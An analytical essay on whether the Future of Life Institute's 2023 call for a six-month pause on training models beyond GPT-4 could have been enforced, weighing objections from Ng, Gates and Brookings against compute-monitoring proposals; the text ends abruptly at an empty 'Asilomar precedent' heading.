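# The objection that the 2023 six-month AI pause could not be enforced

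## What the 2023 letter asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked the world's AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is an American nonprofit that has campaigned since 2014 against large-scale risks from technology. GPT-4 was then the newest large language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) from OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out, and became public on 28 March. Critics immediately objected that nobody could enforce such a pause. Judging that objection requires knowing what the letter proposed, which was both narrower and vaguer than much of the commentary suggested.

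### Who wrote it and who signed

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several AI nonprofits and with experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner at the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The other signatories first saw the letter when the institute asked them to sign. Elon Musk, the best-known of them, attracted suspicion because he had business interests in AI and his foundation is a major donor to the institute. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, said Musk had no role in the drafting.

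Other prominent signatories included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A few researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed, but they could not bind their employer. Vice noted in *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* that nobody from OpenAI had signed. OpenAI had the most advanced model at the time.

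Counts of the letter's signatures vary by date and source. Kahn (2023) reported over 1,100 on 29 March, in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Two days later Reuters reported more than 1,800, while Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed over 30,000. The gap is probably due to a backlog. Pranksters had entered the names of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, China's president Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and the Future of Life Institute then stopped displaying new signatures until it had checked each one. The institute listed 27,565 in a PDF of 5 May 2023, and the counter on its website stood at 31,810 in 2026, so "more than 30,000" is a safe figure.

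### The request, clause by clause

The institute wanted to stop training runs that would produce models more powerful than GPT-4. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that run. A hypothetical run using 10,000 chips, each performing 10^14 operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), would take about 8.6 × 10^24 operations. The request did not cover using finished models to answer users' questions.

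The institute addressed its request to "all AI labs", though it wrote in its FAQ that only "a very small pool of actors" could train the most capable models of the day. That helps the proposal, because inspectors could watch these few frontier developers much more easily than every laboratory on Earth.

The letter asked for a pause of at least six months. It gave no maximum and no explicit condition for ending the pause, only a general principle that developers should build powerful systems once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. A signatory could therefore expect work to resume in the autumn or think it might not resume for decades. Readers of LessWrong, an online forum with a long interest in AI risk, quickly noticed this ambiguity. In the comments under the Future of Life Institute's *FLI open letter*, the forum's copy of the text, one reader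 declined to sign because he did not believe that anyone could find protocols to prove future systems safe in six months. Another replied that "at least" left room for an indefinite pause.

The letter set its threshold at GPT-4, but there is no agreed measure of how powerful a model is. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI firm Hugging Face, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful. OpenAI had withheld details of how it built GPT-4, so a rival could not easily tell whether its own next training run would exceed the threshold. The letter gave no number, but a few days later the institute suggested training compute as a proxy in its FAQ.

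The institute also asked that the pause be "public and verifiable", but the letter does not use the word "enforce". Verification means checking from outside that a developer or a country is keeping to the pause, for example by examining a data centre's records to see what its chips have been computing. Enforcement means penalising breaches heavily enough that developers and countries comply. A court might fine a company, for example, or a ministry might cut off its supply of chips. Either can exist without the other. Developers might admit inspectors under an agreement with no penalties, and a legislature might set enormous fines for an offence that no one can detect.

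The pause was also to "include all key actors", but the institute did not list them or name any country in the letter. Readers had to decide for themselves whether a Chinese company or a military programme was a key actor. This omission is nearly the whole problem for a voluntary pause, because each developer's willingness to stop depends on who else stops.

### A voluntary pause, then a moratorium

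The letter proposed two stages, starting with a voluntary pause by developers. The third sentence of the request adds that if such a pause "cannot be enacted quickly", "governments should step in and institute ..." The moratorium would have the force of law.

Press reports and critics often called both requests a moratorium, but in the letter that word referred only to what governments should impose if companies did not pause voluntarily. Showing that companies will never stop on their own therefore undermines only the voluntary pause. A critic of the moratorium must show either that governments could not carry it out or that they should not try, and these two claims need different evidence.

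The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if a pause could not be enacted "quickly", but it said very little about how. It set no deadline for the pause to begin and named no one to decide whether the labs had taken too long. It provided for no enforcing body or penalties, and described no way for inspectors to detect a forbidden training run. Short open letters rarely include such details, but readers who wanted to know how the halt would work in practice had to look elsewhere, and the Future of Life Institute did not publish its policy recommendations until 12 April.

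Later in the letter, the institute did ask for some of the missing means of enforcement. It wanted developers and policymakers to speed up work on new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, and on "oversight and tracking" of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, "in parallel" with the pause. A moratorium in the spring of 2023 would therefore have begun before the agencies best placed to enforce it existed. The BBC's *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training* (2023) reports that the UK had ruled out a dedicated AI regulator.

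In the same week as the letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president Marc Rotenberg had signed it, asked an existing regulator, the US Federal Trade Commission, to stop new releases of GPT models. The commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices. An order to stop releases would not have prevented OpenAI from training new models.

### What the pause left alone, and what it was for

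The institute asked for "merely a stepping back" from a race towards ever-larger and less predictable models, not a halt to AI research in general. It added in the FAQ that systems already on the market could stay there, so GPT-4 and every product that other firms were building on it would have remained in use. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of existing systems, found it ironic that the institute worried about GPT-4's successors but did not address the many complaints about GPT-4.

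Because the letter drew the line at GPT-4, a laboratory whose best model was weaker could go on training until it caught up. One commenter on LessWrong argued that only OpenAI would really have to stop training models more powerful than its best one, so the pause would erase its lead and leave several companies competing at about the same level. The institute said in the FAQ that six months is too short for others to catch up, but it was referring more to rival countries than to rival firms.

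The institute wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI. Outside experts would audit and oversee these protocols, and any system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That standard comes from criminal law and is very demanding for software whose makers cannot fully explain its behaviour. Research would shift towards making existing systems more accurate and easier to interpret. The proposed policies included regulators, tracking of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real, a system of auditing and certification, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. The institute conceded in the FAQ that all this would take longer than six months.

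The letter also cited OpenAI's own statement from February that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of the compute they use. The institute replied, "That point is now." OpenAI, the leading developer, had therefore already accepted in principle that a limit on training might one day be necessary, but it had not agreed to a date.

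Few early signatories seem to have expected a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 of them and received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews. Almost none of the contributors had signed with much hope that developers would stop for six months. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Several wanted to get politicians' attention. The roboticist Alan Winfield said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." The study was a course paper, and its sample was too small and self-selected to represent the 30,000 people who signed. But Bengio, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, gave a similar account of his own signature. He called the hope of persuading the companies "slim" and suspected that many people inside them would welcome rules that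 also bound their competitors.

The doubts about the companies were justified. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the developers had not paused and had, if anything, sped up.

### The first week's reactions

In a YouGov (2023) poll of 20,810 US adults on 3 April, 69% supported a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". The question first told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", which may well have increased support. *New survey*, a LessWrong post about the poll, raises the same concern.

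Specialists received the letter much more harshly, and the critics had little in common. Some of the angriest were Gebru, Mitchell and two colleagues, whose well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models is the letter's first reference. In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they said that the harms of AI are already happening and come from the conduct of the people and corporations that deploy it, and they asked for regulation of that conduct. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking.

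The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan shared the complaint about present harms and added a practical one. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, they argued that containment suits nuclear weapons but not language models, which are far cheaper to build and rely on widely shared knowledge. They pointed to a compressed model that already ran on a 2020 laptop. But that model was in the class of GPT-3, two generations of OpenAI's releases below the systems the institute wanted to stop, so it is better evidence of where the technology was heading than of a flaw in the proposed pause.

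Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, refused to sign because he thought the institute was "asking for too little", though he considered six months better than nothing. Others worried about foreign rivals. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, an industry-funded think tank, said that a pause would give China an advantage. The investor Daniel Petre, quoted by Meyer (2023) in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, saw no chance that the Chinese or the Russians would stop because American companies had.

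Others could not see how anyone would carry out a pause. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was asked why he could not simply email his engineers to tell them to stop. He replied that this would mean little if others carried on, and that he saw no effective way to pause without governments, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office, said in an interview quoted by Axios in *AI's great "pause" debate* that she had heard plenty of talk about pulling the plug and was "not sure there is a single plug". The computer scientist Andrew Ng agreed with Pichai that only governments could stop every team, but thought they should not. A few days later, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates asked who would stop and whether every country would agree.

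## Why Ng and Gates opposed the pause

Ng and Gates both doubted that AI developers would stop training in response to an open letter. Ng thought governments could stop the developers but should not. Gates doubted that every country would agree to stop. By 2026 he was saying that he would probably support a global slowdown if anyone had a credible plan for one.

Both men have business interests in AI. Ng runs an AI teaching company and a fund that starts AI firms. Gates co-founded Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, but he left Microsoft's board in 2020, and Gizmodo reports that he says profits from his active technology investments go only to his foundation.

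### Ng's dilemma

Ng replied to the letter on Twitter on 29 March 2023, the day after it became public. He saw no realistic way to stop every team from building larger language models unless governments stepped in. He thought it would be anti-competitive, a terrible precedent and awful innovation policy for governments to halt a technology they did not understand. He repeated the argument on 7 April in a public conversation with Yann LeCun. He said labs and countries were competing too hard to slow down on request, and that passing laws to make them slow down would be even worse than asking.

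The letter's two-stage plan presents a dilemma. The labs will ignore a voluntary pause. If governments impose one, the labs may well obey, but everyone will be worse off than if the labs had carried on.

Ng doubted that a voluntary pause would work, and it could fail even if no lab were reckless. Two rival labs might both prefer that they both stop for six months. But if one stops, the other can win customers and recruit researchers by continuing, and if one continues, the other falls behind by stopping. Each lab therefore does better to continue whatever its rival does, so both end up racing although neither wanted to. An open letter doesn't change these incentives, but a law does, because it penalises a lab that continues and each lab knows its rival faces the same penalty. Ng did not spell this out, but it explains how he could call a voluntary pause unworkable and still allow that governments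 might impose one.

The prediction in this half of the dilemma came true. Google's chief executive gave much the same reason for not stopping, and a year later none of the developers had paused. This is good evidence of how labs respond to a request alone, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a pact that let each lab inspect the others, because nobody tried one.

Ng's objection to a moratorium is a value judgement, so events cannot settle it as they could a prediction, though it rests partly on facts that can be disputed. A halt at the level of GPT-4 would have restrained OpenAI and let weaker rivals catch up, which is hard to describe as harm to competition. On the other hand, a government order for all the leading firms to stop and restart together would look a lot like the collusion that competition authorities exist to prevent. But the judgement depends mostly on how dangerous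 the next models are. Someone who saw a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would accept a lot of bad innovation policy to avoid it, whereas Ng told LeCun that AI escaping human control was implausible for decades and maybe for centuries.

### What Ng thought a pause would cost

Ng made his wider case that month in the opening column of *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage, Detecting Generated Text, Italy Bans ChatGPT*, an issue of The Batch, his company's weekly newsletter. He wrote that ChatGPT was already delivering value to hundreds of millions of people. In the conversation with LeCun, he had mentioned education and health care in particular and argued that a model better than GPT-4 would improve all such uses. He did not estimate the loss from a delay. GPT-4 would have stayed in use, so the pause would have delayed only its successors' improvements by six months, though even a modest improvement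 would have some value with that many users.

He also thought the letter exaggerated the harms. He accepted that bias, unfairness, job losses and concentrated power were real problems. But he considered the idea of humanity losing control of a runaway system another form of hype, which led people to overestimate what AI could do and distracted them from those problems. He told LeCun that governments could make companies shut down their servers if a system did cause harm.

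Ng expected safety to come from further development. His example was the step from GPT-3, which continued a user's text, to ChatGPT, which its developers had trained further to follow instructions. He thought the newer models were much less toxic, though they still made things up. This is a reasonable argument against halting all AI research but a weaker one against the letter, because developers can train an existing model to follow instructions better without building a more powerful one, and the letter called for more work of that kind.

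LeCun objected more broadly to delaying research, which he said smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". He recalled that the Ottoman Empire had stopped the printing press and then, in his telling, became an intellectual backwater. He was happy for governments to regulate AI products, as they regulate drugs, cars and aircraft, but not research and development. Ng agreed with almost all of this, except for research on dangerous pathogens. Their rule would let a regulator keep an unsafe model off the market while its developer trained the next one. The letter proposed nearly the reverse, leaving existing models on sale and pausing the next training runs.

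Instead of a pause, Ng proposed more safety research, greater transparency, audits and public money for basic research. The letter also recommended most of these. He and the signatories disagreed mainly about whether to stop training in the meantime. He did not oppose all government action, since his original post proposed regulations on transparency and auditing.

### Six months out of fifty years

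Ng's last argument against the pause was that it was too short to matter. In the newsletter he described a "decades-long journey toward AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system about as capable as a person at all kinds of mental work. He had talked with LeCun about another 30 or 50 years of progress. Six months is 1% of 50 years, and he could not see how pausing for the first 1% would help. LeCun added that it was too early to discuss making such systems safe, and compared doing so to designing seat belts for a car that does not exist.

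By 2026 this premise looked weak. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed in July, reports that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented there that the labs were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer.

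These people work in the industry and may overrate their own products. Ng has not changed his mind. In early 2026, Briefly reported his view under the headline *Andrew Ng says AGI is decades away*. Much depends on how AGI is defined. LeCun's tests in 2023 included clearing a table and learning to drive in 20 hours, and a system might fail both and still automate AI research. Ng could dismiss the pause as trivial only if AGI under a strict definition was far off and nothing very dangerous or disruptive would arrive much sooner. The employees' statement came 40 months after the letter, and six months is 15% of that time.

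A six-month halt in 2023 might still have delayed the systems of 2026 by less than six months. Developers could have spent the time buying chips, collecting data and improving their methods, then trained faster once the pause ended. Ng may have been right that the pause would have achieved little, though for a different reason than he gave.

### Ng in 2026

Ng still opposes slowing AI down. In his column *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (The Batch, 27 March 2026), he accused an "anti-AI coalition" of looking for whatever arguments would slow progress. He cited a large British study which found that warnings of human extinction largely failed to persuade the public, while messages about AI in warfare, the environment, lost jobs and harm to children were more effective. He called each of these a serious subject and said he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, although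 he deeply disagreed with them. He objected to lobbyists, politicians and companies choosing whichever fear was most persuasive.

He used nuclear power as an example of the harm exaggerated fear can do. He argued that oil companies spent years encouraging alarm about reactors, and that the resulting restrictions led to millions of early deaths from air pollution from other power sources. The comparison supports his case only if the dangers of AI are as exaggerated as he thinks those of reactors were, which is the point in dispute.

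Ng wanted governments to limit harmful applications and leave development alone. He therefore supported a White House proposal for federal rules that would override state laws restricting AI development. He warned that a single state with an unproductive law could stifle development across the country and potentially across the world. His warning implies that laws can slow AI development, which is consistent with his position in 2023, when he never claimed that a moratorium would fail to stop anyone.

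Ng has also become more suspicious of the AI companies. He opened a later 2026 column in The Batch by describing years of intense lobbying for AI laws that would suppress open-source AI or serve "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In an interview that August, according to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026), he accused a handful of big labs of exaggerating risks to win rules that protect them from competitors. The accusation is hard to test because a company that sincerely feared its own technology might ask for the same rules. Rules that slowed every frontier developer would cost the leaders money, but they might also keep smaller rivals away.

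### Whether a government could have done it

Ng said little about how a government would halt training. *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, which the Washington think tank Brookings published soon after the letter, covers this in more detail and is the fullest contemporary case against a moratorium in the United States.

The article objects to the pause first because it would delay AI's benefits, and then on legal grounds. No federal or state body had clear authority to order a halt. The Federal Trade Commission exists to protect competition, whereas a pause order would have made companies stop and restart in lockstep. Congress has broad but limited power over interstate commerce. There was also a "good (though untested)" argument that the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive information, gives a company the right to train a model on data it has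 lawfully obtained. Opponents would have gone to court at once, and a judge who suspended the order while hearing the case could have used up most of the six months.

Brookings considered the practical difficulties just as serious. The government was not going to raid companies, and it lacked the staff and technology to check them. It would have had to ask companies and universities to certify that they were not doing forbidden work, with no easy way to list who should certify. Unless a whistleblower came forward, breaches would be "nearly impossible to detect". Inspectors can look for uranium and centrifuges, which are scarce and have few uses, but AI needs data and computing power, which are easy to obtain and have countless innocent uses.

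Ng was probably too pessimistic about enforcing a pause on the largest training runs. The issue of The Batch in which he called the pause unworkable led its news section with a shortage of computing power. Cloud providers could not meet demand, Nvidia typically took months to deliver its AI chips, Microsoft was rationing them among its own teams, and OpenAI had had to slow its development. Small amounts of computing power were easy to get in 2023, but anyone who wanted enough to surpass GPT-4 had to wait for it, and the suppliers knew who these customers were.

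The article also raises objections that do not depend on how scarce chips are. Lawmakers would have had to choose a measure of a model's size, set a limit, decide who would do the measuring and close loopholes. They would also have had to decide whether to restrict research that might later let developers build powerful systems with less training. As the six months ran out, people would have disagreed about whether to extend the pause, end it or change the rules, and companies could not have planned hiring or investment around the result. An American moratorium would also have had no force abroad, where governments and companies would have carried on.

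A moratorium that nobody can enforce could still delay benefits and end the United States' lead if respectable American companies obeyed it and everyone else ignored it. The country would then bear the full burden of stopping, while dangerous systems still appeared elsewhere. Gates made the same worry central to his objection.

### Gates's three questions

Gates told Reuters in early April 2023 that asking one group to pause would not solve the challenges. He said he did not understand who the signatories thought could stop, whether every country would agree to stop, or why they should.

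The letter answered Gates's first two questions poorly, since it named neither the "key actors" nor any country. A moratorium in one country would meet Ng's practical objection but not Gates's, because a US law could bind OpenAI and Google but not a laboratory in Beijing.

Gates's third question is about whether the danger justified stopping at all, so a complete list of companies and a treaty that every government had signed would not answer it. In 2023 he saw great benefits in AI and preferred to identify the risky areas and work on them.

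He developed the point about other countries in an interview in May, arguing that if only the "good guys" paused, they would mostly hurt themselves. On this view, a partial pause can be worse than none, because the developers most willing to stop are likely to be the most careful, and each month they pause gives careless developers time to catch up. The strength of this objection to the letter depends on how close those rivals were, since a developer two years behind could not have taken the lead in six months. The argument is much stronger against a long pause, or a short one that governments keep extending.

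### What changed for Gates

Gates returned to the subject in *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, published on his website, Gates Notes, on 26 August 2026. He wrote that he would "likely support" a credible plan to slow AI down globally, but did not think it would happen. Gizmodo reports that he attributed this to strong political and commercial pressure to go "full speed ahead".

By then Gates had largely answered his own question about why anyone should stop. In *Guest essay*, an abridged reprint of the same text, he says he has always wished innovation could go faster, but his feelings about AI are "more complicated" because people need time to prepare. He expects many jobs to disappear for good and thinks AI will help criminals with very limited skills to attack individuals, companies and governments. He also fears the outcome that Ng dismissed. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes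 Major Limits On AI Development* quotes his warning that more powerful models could begin to act against human interests and that "we could lose control". Only his 2023 doubts about who would stop and whether every country would agree remain.

The measures he does propose would mostly slow the use of AI and would not stop a developer from training a more powerful model. He would tax robots and AI tokens, the small units of text by which companies measure a model's work. He would also reserve some jobs for people and phase AI into others over years or decades. A government could do all this without asking a rival to do the same, although its firms might then lose business to countries that don't.

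Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reports that Gates wants a new organisation that borrows from nuclear inspections and the regulation of international aviation. This is hard to reconcile with his pessimism, because countries that let inspectors into their data centres would already have accepted one of the hardest parts of a slowdown. They would still have to agree on a limit for the inspectors to check. His doubts about the incentives may also have been a little too strong. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that within three weeks several leading AI executives had endorsed a coordinated slowdown, though Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed it.

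Gates also urged the countries that host the leading developers to start meeting at once, before competition makes cooperation harder. By that reasoning, they would have agreed more easily in 2023, when he questioned why anyone should stop.

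## How the letter's supporters answered

Ng's practical objection was that no pause could work unless governments stepped in, but the letter had already proposed government intervention as its fallback. In the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, Stuart Russell said that AI was moving fast and governments slowly, so regulation needed a pause to catch up. That slowness might also have delayed a moratorium, though a temporary ban takes less drafting than a whole system of regulation.

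Ng's remark to LeCun about shutting down servers also weakens his case, because a government that can shut down the servers answering users' questions can also shut down the ones training the next model. So Ng disagreed with the signatories mainly about timing, since he would have waited for a system to cause harm and they wanted to act before anyone built it.

Waiting until a product has hurt people does make enforcement easier, because officials then know which company to shut down and can explain why. Under a moratorium, they would have to look for training runs that customers never see. But a shutdown order only helps if the harm appears early and ends when the servers stop. It would do little about a model that someone had already leaked.

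In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, cited China's approval process for chatbots as proof that governments can delay the release of AI if they want to. The example is fair evidence about releases but weaker evidence about training, which a company can continue while it waits for approval.

### The institute's plan for enforcement

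The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (12 April 2023) gave governments seven recommendations to follow whether or not the labs paused. The most important for enforcement was to control access to computing power. The institute argued that officials can monitor computing power more easily than talent, data or algorithms, because they can measure it and only a few companies supply the chips.

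An organisation that wanted a large amount of specialised computing power would first have to complete a risk assessment, including a detailed plan for reducing the risks. Governments would monitor the data centres on their territory. Firmware, the basic software built into a chip, would alert regulators to any unauthorised large training run. Chip suppliers and cloud computing companies would have to check who their big customers were, much as banks do.

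In 2022, the United States had already begun requiring licences to export many chips to certain countries. The institute noted two gaps in these controls: nobody needed a licence to gather chips inside the United States, and Chinese companies had got round the controls by renting computing power from cloud providers. The first gap would have mattered most for a pause, because the leading developer was American.

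The Future of Life Institute wanted national AI agencies with the authority to set a threshold for supervision, demand impact assessments and act on the risks they found. It also wanted strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful.

This answers the complaint that the signatories had no idea how to enforce anything. But none of the seven recommendations is an order to stop training, and most would have taken years, since the agencies did not yet exist and chipmakers would have had to add the alarms. A government that wanted a moratorium by the summer of 2023 could have used little of this immediately, apart from the checks on big customers.

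### Few developers to watch

The institute's claim that only "a very small pool of actors" could train such models was, if anything, an understatement in March 2023. Its policy paper reproduced an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, that OpenAI had used about eight times as much training compute for GPT-4 as Google had for Minerva, the next largest model. Inspectors would have had to monitor one company above the threshold and a handful approaching it.

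The pool of developers has grown since 2023. Epoch AI's list of those with models trained on more than 10^25 operations, about half its estimate for GPT-4, includes the Saudi oil company Aramco. A run of GPT-4's size also no longer stands out. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 of them a month, or one every 31 hours. The argument that there were few developers to monitor was sound for a six-month pause in 2023, but would have weakened steadily over a longer halt at the same level.

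### Drawing the line in training compute

With training compute as its proxy for a model's power, the Future of Life Institute could propose a pause on runs above some threshold. Anyone with the right records can work out the figure:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. For GPT-4, outsiders have had to estimate these numbers. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forecast from before the model's release, assumes that OpenAI mostly used Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. Lee puts the training time at 90 to 100 days. With 20,000 chips at 40% utilisation for 95 days (8.2 million seconds), the sum is:

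20,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.2 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

The number of chips is the least certain input. Some outsiders suggest 10,000, which would halve the total unless the run took twice as long. A second calculation gives a total similar to the original. *GPT-4 Predictions* implies about 3.1 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3. OpenAI used about 71 times as much for GPT-4, according to the estimate in the institute's policy paper, so the total comes to 2.2 × 10^25. The two calculations may share some guesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

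The institute had a good answer on whether a compute threshold could be measured and written into law. Outsiders usually depend on what developers choose to reveal. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), for example, takes its chip counts, training times and utilisation rates from the developers' own publications where possible. But a regulator with the power to demand those records could quickly calculate how much computation a training run used. The European Union later wrote a threshold of 10^25 operations into its AI Act.

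### How the line ages

A fixed compute threshold gets weaker as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It models capability as C = k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. It estimates k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

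That figure is very uncertain. Estimates across the three families ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold gain a year, and a different way of choosing the leading models gave a central estimate of ninefold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of threefold. As an illustration, the table applies three of these rates to GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, assuming that algorithms keep improving at a constant rate even while the largest training runs are paused.

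| Yearly gain in efficiency | Reduction in compute needed after six months | Reduction after three years | Operations needed to match GPT-4 after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 27 times | 7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 2.4 times | 216 times | 9 × 10^22 |
| 9 times | 3 times | 729 times | 3 × 10^22 |

The problem is tolerable over six months. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Six months of better algorithms at constant compute would add about 0.15, a seventh of that gap. Three years would add about 0.9, most of the gap. OpenAI needed 20,000 of the chips in the example above for GPT-4. After three years at the sixfold rate, a developer could match it with about 93, a number that many universities own.

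Two of the institute's arguments would then conflict. A regulator would have to raise the threshold as computing power gets cheaper to keep the list of supervised developers short, but lower it to keep out models better than GPT-4. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors must either monitor more and more computing power or start with a great deal of it. Tegmark recognised the danger early. When Albergotti (2023) asked him about smaller and more efficient models in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, he said they made "everything even more scary" and compared them to nuclear weapons that fit in a suitcase.

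Developers have since confirmed much of this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. So Anthropic had reached the frontier of 2026 with at most about five times GPT-4's estimated compute. A regulator relying on those public estimates would typically have overstated the compute used.

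backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on checking compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong). Another user replied that Kaplan had described most of the year's models, so the strongest might have used more compute. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is a reason to keep monitoring it even if no single compute threshold identifies the dangerous models.

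More compute no longer guarantees a better model, even from the same company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training, the later stage when a developer teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. Ho and colleagues still rate GPT-5 well above GPT-4.5.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each lab set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lab would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better algorithms in that first stage. But Kaplan pointed out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A limit on loss alone would have missed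 many of the gains that made GPT-5 better than its predecessor.

### Yudkowsky's worldwide ban

Yudkowsky had anticipated the ageing problem in the TIME article explaining why he would not sign the letter. He wanted a ceiling on training compute that governments would lower over the years to compensate for more efficient algorithms. If the ceiling started at GPT-4's level and fell at the sixfold rate, after three years it would be less than a third of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

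Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed with Gates that a halt by some countries would not be enough, and concluded that every country must be made to stop. His moratorium would be indefinite and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down all large clusters of AI chips and track every chip sold. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

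Yudkowsky gives the most complete answer to the objection that a pause could not be enforced, because he says what happens to a country that refuses. Enforcing a pause that completely might mean risking war. Anyone who thinks human extinction is the likely alternative may accept that risk, but someone who puts the danger at 1% would probably consider the risk of war worse. His argument supports Gates's doubts about the letter as much as it answers them, since both men thought a six-month pause by willing labs would change very little.

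Later advocates still favored mandatory limits and proposed new institutions to enforce them. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) called voluntary commitments from companies insufficient and recommended a worldwide cap on training compute. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposed a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large training runs. He acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless computing from dangerous computing.

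### Whether rivals could catch up

The record of 2023 supports the institute's claim that six months was too short for rivals to catch up. Nobody paused, and Anthropic was one of the best-funded rivals, but its Claude 2, released four months after GPT-4, scores 1.40 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, against 1.60 for GPT-4. Anthropic first passed GPT-4 in March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, with Claude 3 Opus, which scores 1.67. A less experienced developer abroad would be unlikely to have caught up in six months.

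The claim would have been much weaker later. Ho and colleagues found that by late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 points of each other, and the frontier was advancing by 0.55 points a year. Less than five months of progress therefore separated the ten models, which included some from OpenAI, Google and Musk's company xAI. If one of these companies had stopped alone for six months, several rivals could have overtaken it.

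Gates had also asked whether every country would agree to stop. Tegmark thought people exaggerated the problem with China. He told Albergotti that the Chinese government, fearing that one of its technology companies might build a superintelligence and overthrow it, had restrained them more than the American government had restrained its own. Each government would so have a selfish reason to control its developers, and talks between governments could follow. His argument is plausible for private companies, which he said were doing most of the research, but it gives a government much less reason to stop a programme it runs itself.

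### The Asilomar precedent

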